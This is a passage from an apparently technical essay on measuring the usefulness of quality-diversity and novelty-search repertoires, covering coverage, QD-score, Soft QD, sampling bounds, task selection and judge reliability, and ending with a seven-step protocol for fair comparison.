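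Suppose behaviour space has 100 cells, and only ten will ever be needed. Repertoire A fills 80 cells, including two of the ten, while repertoire B fills 30, including eight of the ten. Each task needs one of the ten, chosen at random. The user doesn't know which, so she tests stored behaviours in random order until one passes or none are left.

| | Repertoire A | Repertoire B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 100 | 80 | 30 |
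| Cells filled, out of the ten that matter | 2 | 8 |
| Average tests per task | 72 | 18 |
| Usefulness if tests are free | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Usefulness if each test costs 0.005 | −0.16 | 0.71 |

A has better coverage than B but does worse on the tasks. If we count the effort of testing behaviours, A is worse than having no repertoire, because the user spends most of that effort on behaviours she will never need. This can easily happen when the useful behaviours are hard to reach, as in the charging task, where the region where whole swarms survived was among the least explored.

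Whether B is better depends on how often tasks come from those ten cells. Suppose a share p of the tasks comes from them and the rest come evenly from all 100. If the number of tests doesn't matter, A succeeds on 0.8 − 0.6p of the tasks and B on 0.3 + 0.5p, so B is better only if p is above about 45%. Someone choosing between the repertoires can calculate this break-even point and judge whether the real share is likely to be above or below it.

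Coverage also depends on how the experimenter divides the behaviour space into cells. Lin and colleagues use 512 or 1,024 cells, while Tjanaka and colleagues use 10,000. A set of 300 behaviours could fill 59% of 512 cells but at most 3% of 10,000, so percentages from different papers are rarely comparable. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may be empty because the search missed that behaviour or because the behaviour is impossible.

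*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) measures coverage for a simulated four-legged robot by counting only positions within 30 units of the centre along each axis, because the later goals all lie within that range. This keeps distant, irrelevant places from raising the score, but it also means that a measure that looks independent of the tasks relies on knowledge of them. That is reasonable if the researchers choose the region before they see the results.

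A search that learns its own behaviour description also needs an outside measure, because it would probably score well under the description it learned. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) and *AutoQD* learn their descriptions but measure the results in hand-designed spaces. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) places the results of every method it compares on one common grid.

### Adding quality to the count

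The QD-score adds up the quality of the best candidate in each filled cell. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) used it to compare search methods on wheeled robots in three mazes with several routes to the goal. They ran each method 20 times per maze.

The experiment was meant to produce robots that drove in many different ways. The behaviour description split each run into five parts and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot that reached the goal had a quality of 1,000, so the highest possible QD-score, with such a robot in every cell, was 1,024,000.

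In the easiest maze, most MAP-Elites runs that used this description had QD-scores between 950,000 and a million. Three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, even though each had 100% coverage, with all 1,024 cells filled. Many of their cells held robots that just drove around inside a dead end, a problem that showed up only in the QD-score.

Pure novelty search using facing directions and goal-directed search were among the worst methods in this maze by QD-score. The novelty search looked for the same variety that the score counted, but nothing pushed the robots in each cell towards the goal. In the two harder mazes, goal-directed search was better at reaching the goal than every method that used only facing directions, but worse than every method that used final positions.

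In the hardest maze, methods that searched for different final positions got higher QD-scores than those that searched for different facing directions, even though the score counted facing directions. The robots that learned to get through the maze apparently did so in enough different ways to fill many cells with good solutions. So the best description for judging a repertoire may not be the best one for producing it. A search that used both descriptions was among the best in all three mazes.

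Like coverage, the QD-score assumes that all cells matter equally. Because it adds up quality across cells, it also gives ten excellent behaviours the same score as 100 that are each a tenth as good, even though a user who needs a behaviour that works may be able to use only the excellent ones.

The QD-score also fails when quality can be negative, because filling a cell can then lower the total, as Kent and colleagues point out. In an image-generation test by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, a modern variant of novelty search got a QD-score of −9,310. An empty archive would have scored higher, even though a user could ignore the bad images.

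The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of different behaviours from their similarities to one another, so it doesn't need cells. A hundred copies of one behaviour count as 1, and a hundred behaviours with nothing in common count as 100. Lin and colleagues set the scale so that two random behaviours have a similarity of about 0.37, and such a pair counts as 1.87. *AutoQD* also uses a version that multiplies this number by the average quality. Neither version accounts for the tasks, and adding a poor behaviour can lower the average quality even though nobody has to use it.

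### Potential, later results and savings

Evolvability measures what a population could produce next, so it can reveal value that the current behaviours don't show. But measuring it takes a lot of computation. Doncieux and colleagues made 5,000 offspring per candidate in their maze, or 500,000 evaluations for a population of 100, more than twice as many as the search itself used. The measure also fails if the offspring vary in ways that no task requires.

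Return on later tasks is the measure closest to the definition of usefulness. Laskin and colleagues chose it for their benchmark partly because they saw no good general way to measure how diverse an agent's collected data is. However, return depends on both the value of what the search found and the skill of the algorithm that uses it. Keeping different parts of a pre-trained agent can change the return a great deal, even when the exploration was the same.

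Comparing repertoires also depends on the difficulty of the tasks. Doncieux and colleagues note that a small change in conditions may require no adaptation, while a large one may be too large to adapt to. In either case all the methods score alike, so the experimenter can't tell which repertoire is better.

Different measures can also favour different methods. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* judged eight methods by the diversity of their skills, how well those skills coped with changed conditions, and how well a second controller could combine them. No method came close to the best possible performance in every environment.

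The number of evaluations saved is the easiest measure to convert into money, but it depends on the score the user needs. Suppose a repertoire provides a score of 80 after 100 evaluations, while a search from scratch needs 10,000. The repertoire saves 9,900 evaluations for a user who is satisfied with 80, but it may save none for a user who needs 95 if it contains no behaviour that scores 95 or helps a search reach it.

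Counting evaluations also leaves out the computing used to choose them. In the comparison by Kent and colleagues, a method called BOP-Elites matched the score of MAP-Elites with 700 evaluations instead of 90,000. Like BEACON, it uses a statistical model to choose each evaluation, and the extra computing may not be worthwhile if an evaluation takes only a millisecond.

### Finding the right behaviour in a large repertoire

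Random testing is the worst reasonable way to choose from a repertoire. If the description tells the user where to look, as a map of final positions does for someone with a destination, one test may be enough. *AMPED* (2025) gives a theorem for a case in between, in which the user has sample runs of the behaviour she wants and looks for the stored skill that visits the most similar states:

chance of choosing the wrong skill ≤ 2^S × H × exp(−n × Δ²/2), where Δ = δ − 2ε

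S is the number of states, H the number of steps in a run and n the number of sample runs. The smallest distance between any two skills is δ, and ε is the distance from the wanted behaviour to the nearest skill. With 100 states, 200 steps and Δ = 0.5, about 620 runs guarantee an error below 5%. Reducing Δ to 0.25 raises this to about 2,500 runs. These are upper limits, so far fewer runs may be enough in practice.

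The theorem supports keeping skills well apart, which conflicts with filling every cell of a fine grid, but confusing two nearly identical skills does little harm. The larger limitation is that the user needs examples of the behaviour she wants. A user who has only a reward has to try the skills to see which ones score well.

### When useful behaviours are rare

With 50 behaviour features, there are far more cells than any archive can fill, so nobody can list them and mark the ones that matter. Researchers often project the behaviours onto two or three features and draw a map instead.

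Such a map can hide useful variety. If it shows only where a robot's hand ends up, 40 different routes to the same shelf look like one behaviour, although the other 39 become valuable when a box blocks the usual route. It can also make useless variety look useful. Ten thousand stored behaviours may fill the map evenly while most of them differ only in a slight tremor, and the user still has to test them. Several maps with different features show more, but they still miss any difference that none of those features captures.

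Hedayatian and Nikolaidis measure a repertoire without cells. They give every point b in behaviour space a value:

value(b) = highest value of qualityᵢ × exp(−(distance from b to candidate i)² / 2σ²) over all candidates

The Soft QD Score is the sum of this value over the whole space. Adding a candidate never lowers the score, and as σ shrinks, it approaches an ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid. The choice of σ becomes critical in high dimensions. Two random points with 50 independent features between 0 and 1 are typically about 2.9 apart. A candidate of quality 1 at that distance contributes about 0.35 if σ is 2, but less than one ten-millionth if σ is 0.5.

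It is often more informative to draw behaviours at random from the repertoire and test them on a task. If a share p of the repertoire is useful, the chance that n random draws contain no useful behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the share after n failures:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 1,000 sampled behaviours passes, the useful share is probably below about 0.3%. But a repertoire of a million could still hold nearly 3,000 useful behaviours. If the true share is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 contains no useful behaviours 37% of the time.

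The result limits what random testing can achieve. If 0.3% of behaviours are useful, finding one takes about 330 tests on average. At €5 per test, the warehouse owner would spend over €1,600 to find a gait worth €1,000. She would need a cheap way to narrow down the candidates before testing, such as discarding every robot that falls over.

The 0.3% bound holds only if the behaviours are drawn at random and the test reliably recognises useful ones. A thousand near-copies from one part of the archive provide little evidence about the rest. If the test recognises only half of the useful behaviours, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

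### Choosing tasks and judges

When there are too many possible tasks to try, the experimenter can test a sample. They need nearly 400 independent tasks per repertoire to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that solves 60% of tasks and one that solves 50%. Trying both repertoires on the same tasks usually reduces that number, because an unusually hard task then affects both.

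Some tasks should be held back for a final test. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 behaviour descriptions, and each leads to a repertoire that solves half of all tasks. If she tests each repertoire on the same 12 tasks, the best one will solve about nine by luck. Testing that repertoire on the held-back tasks would correct the overestimate.

Held-out tasks are a reliable test of usefulness only if future tasks resemble them. Wolpert illustrates this with a rule that picks whichever method did worst on held-out data. Over all possible problems, this rule wins as often as picking the method that did best. Nobody would use it, because everyone assumes that new problems will be like the old ones. That assumption is usually reasonable for a robot that stays in the same warehouse, but less so for a repertoire of behaviours meant for unforeseen situations.

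If no program can score the task, a person or a language model has to judge the behaviours. Little direct evidence exists on how reliably either can judge the results of novelty search. In the study by Faldor and colleagues, success tests written by language models matched human judgements only 72.7% of the time.

Errors of that size matter most when useful behaviours are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 behaviours are useful, and a judge is right 72.7% of the time about both useful and useless ones. The judge will approve about seven useful behaviours and 270 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the approved behaviours are useful. A judge who is right 90% of the time will approve nine useful behaviours and 99 useless ones, which raises the share to about 8%. Either judge can shorten the list of behaviours to test properly, but the number approved greatly overestimates the number that are useful.

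A judge should also be independent of the search. If the same language model rates candidates during the search and grades them at the end, the search may have favoured behaviours that the model overrates. *AutoQD* partly guards against a similar problem by measuring diversity with a separate set of random features, though these have the same structure as the ones that guide its search. With human judges, it helps to mix in behaviours from random search and conceal which method produced each one. Showing some behaviours twice reveals how consistent each judge is.

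### A protocol for a fair test

1. **Fix the tasks before looking at the repertoire.** Write down the tasks, their probabilities, what counts as success and the price of a test. Someone who has already seen the behaviours will tend to think of tasks that suit them. Set some tasks aside for the end.
2. **Give every method the same total budget.** Suppose a novelty search uses 200,000 evaluations, and choosing a behaviour takes another 100 for each of 50 tasks. That is 205,000 in total, so a rival that solves each task directly should get 4,100 evaluations per task. With only one task, it should get 200,100.
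3. **Include random search.** Collect a repertoire from randomly drawn candidates, and another from an evolutionary run that picks parents at random. If either does as well on the tasks, the reward for novelty has added nothing.
4. **Include a strong goal-directed rival.** A search on a single misleading score is too easy to beat, so add one that splits the objective into parts. Save everything the rival finds, as *Objectives Are All You Need* does by placing each generation in the same kind of archive that MAP-Elites uses. A goal-directed search can leave a repertoire too.
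5. **Count the cost of selection.** Choose behaviours in the way a later user would, without inside knowledge of which ones work, and charge for every test, including the failures.
6. **Vary the behaviour description.** Repeat the search with at least one other plausible description, and include the evaluations spent on descriptions that didn't work. If the advantage disappears, the credit belongs mostly to the description.
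7. **Use the held-out tasks once, and report every run.** An average over 20 runs can hide three that filled their archives with robots stuck in a dead end, and someone who can afford only one run needs to know how likely that is.
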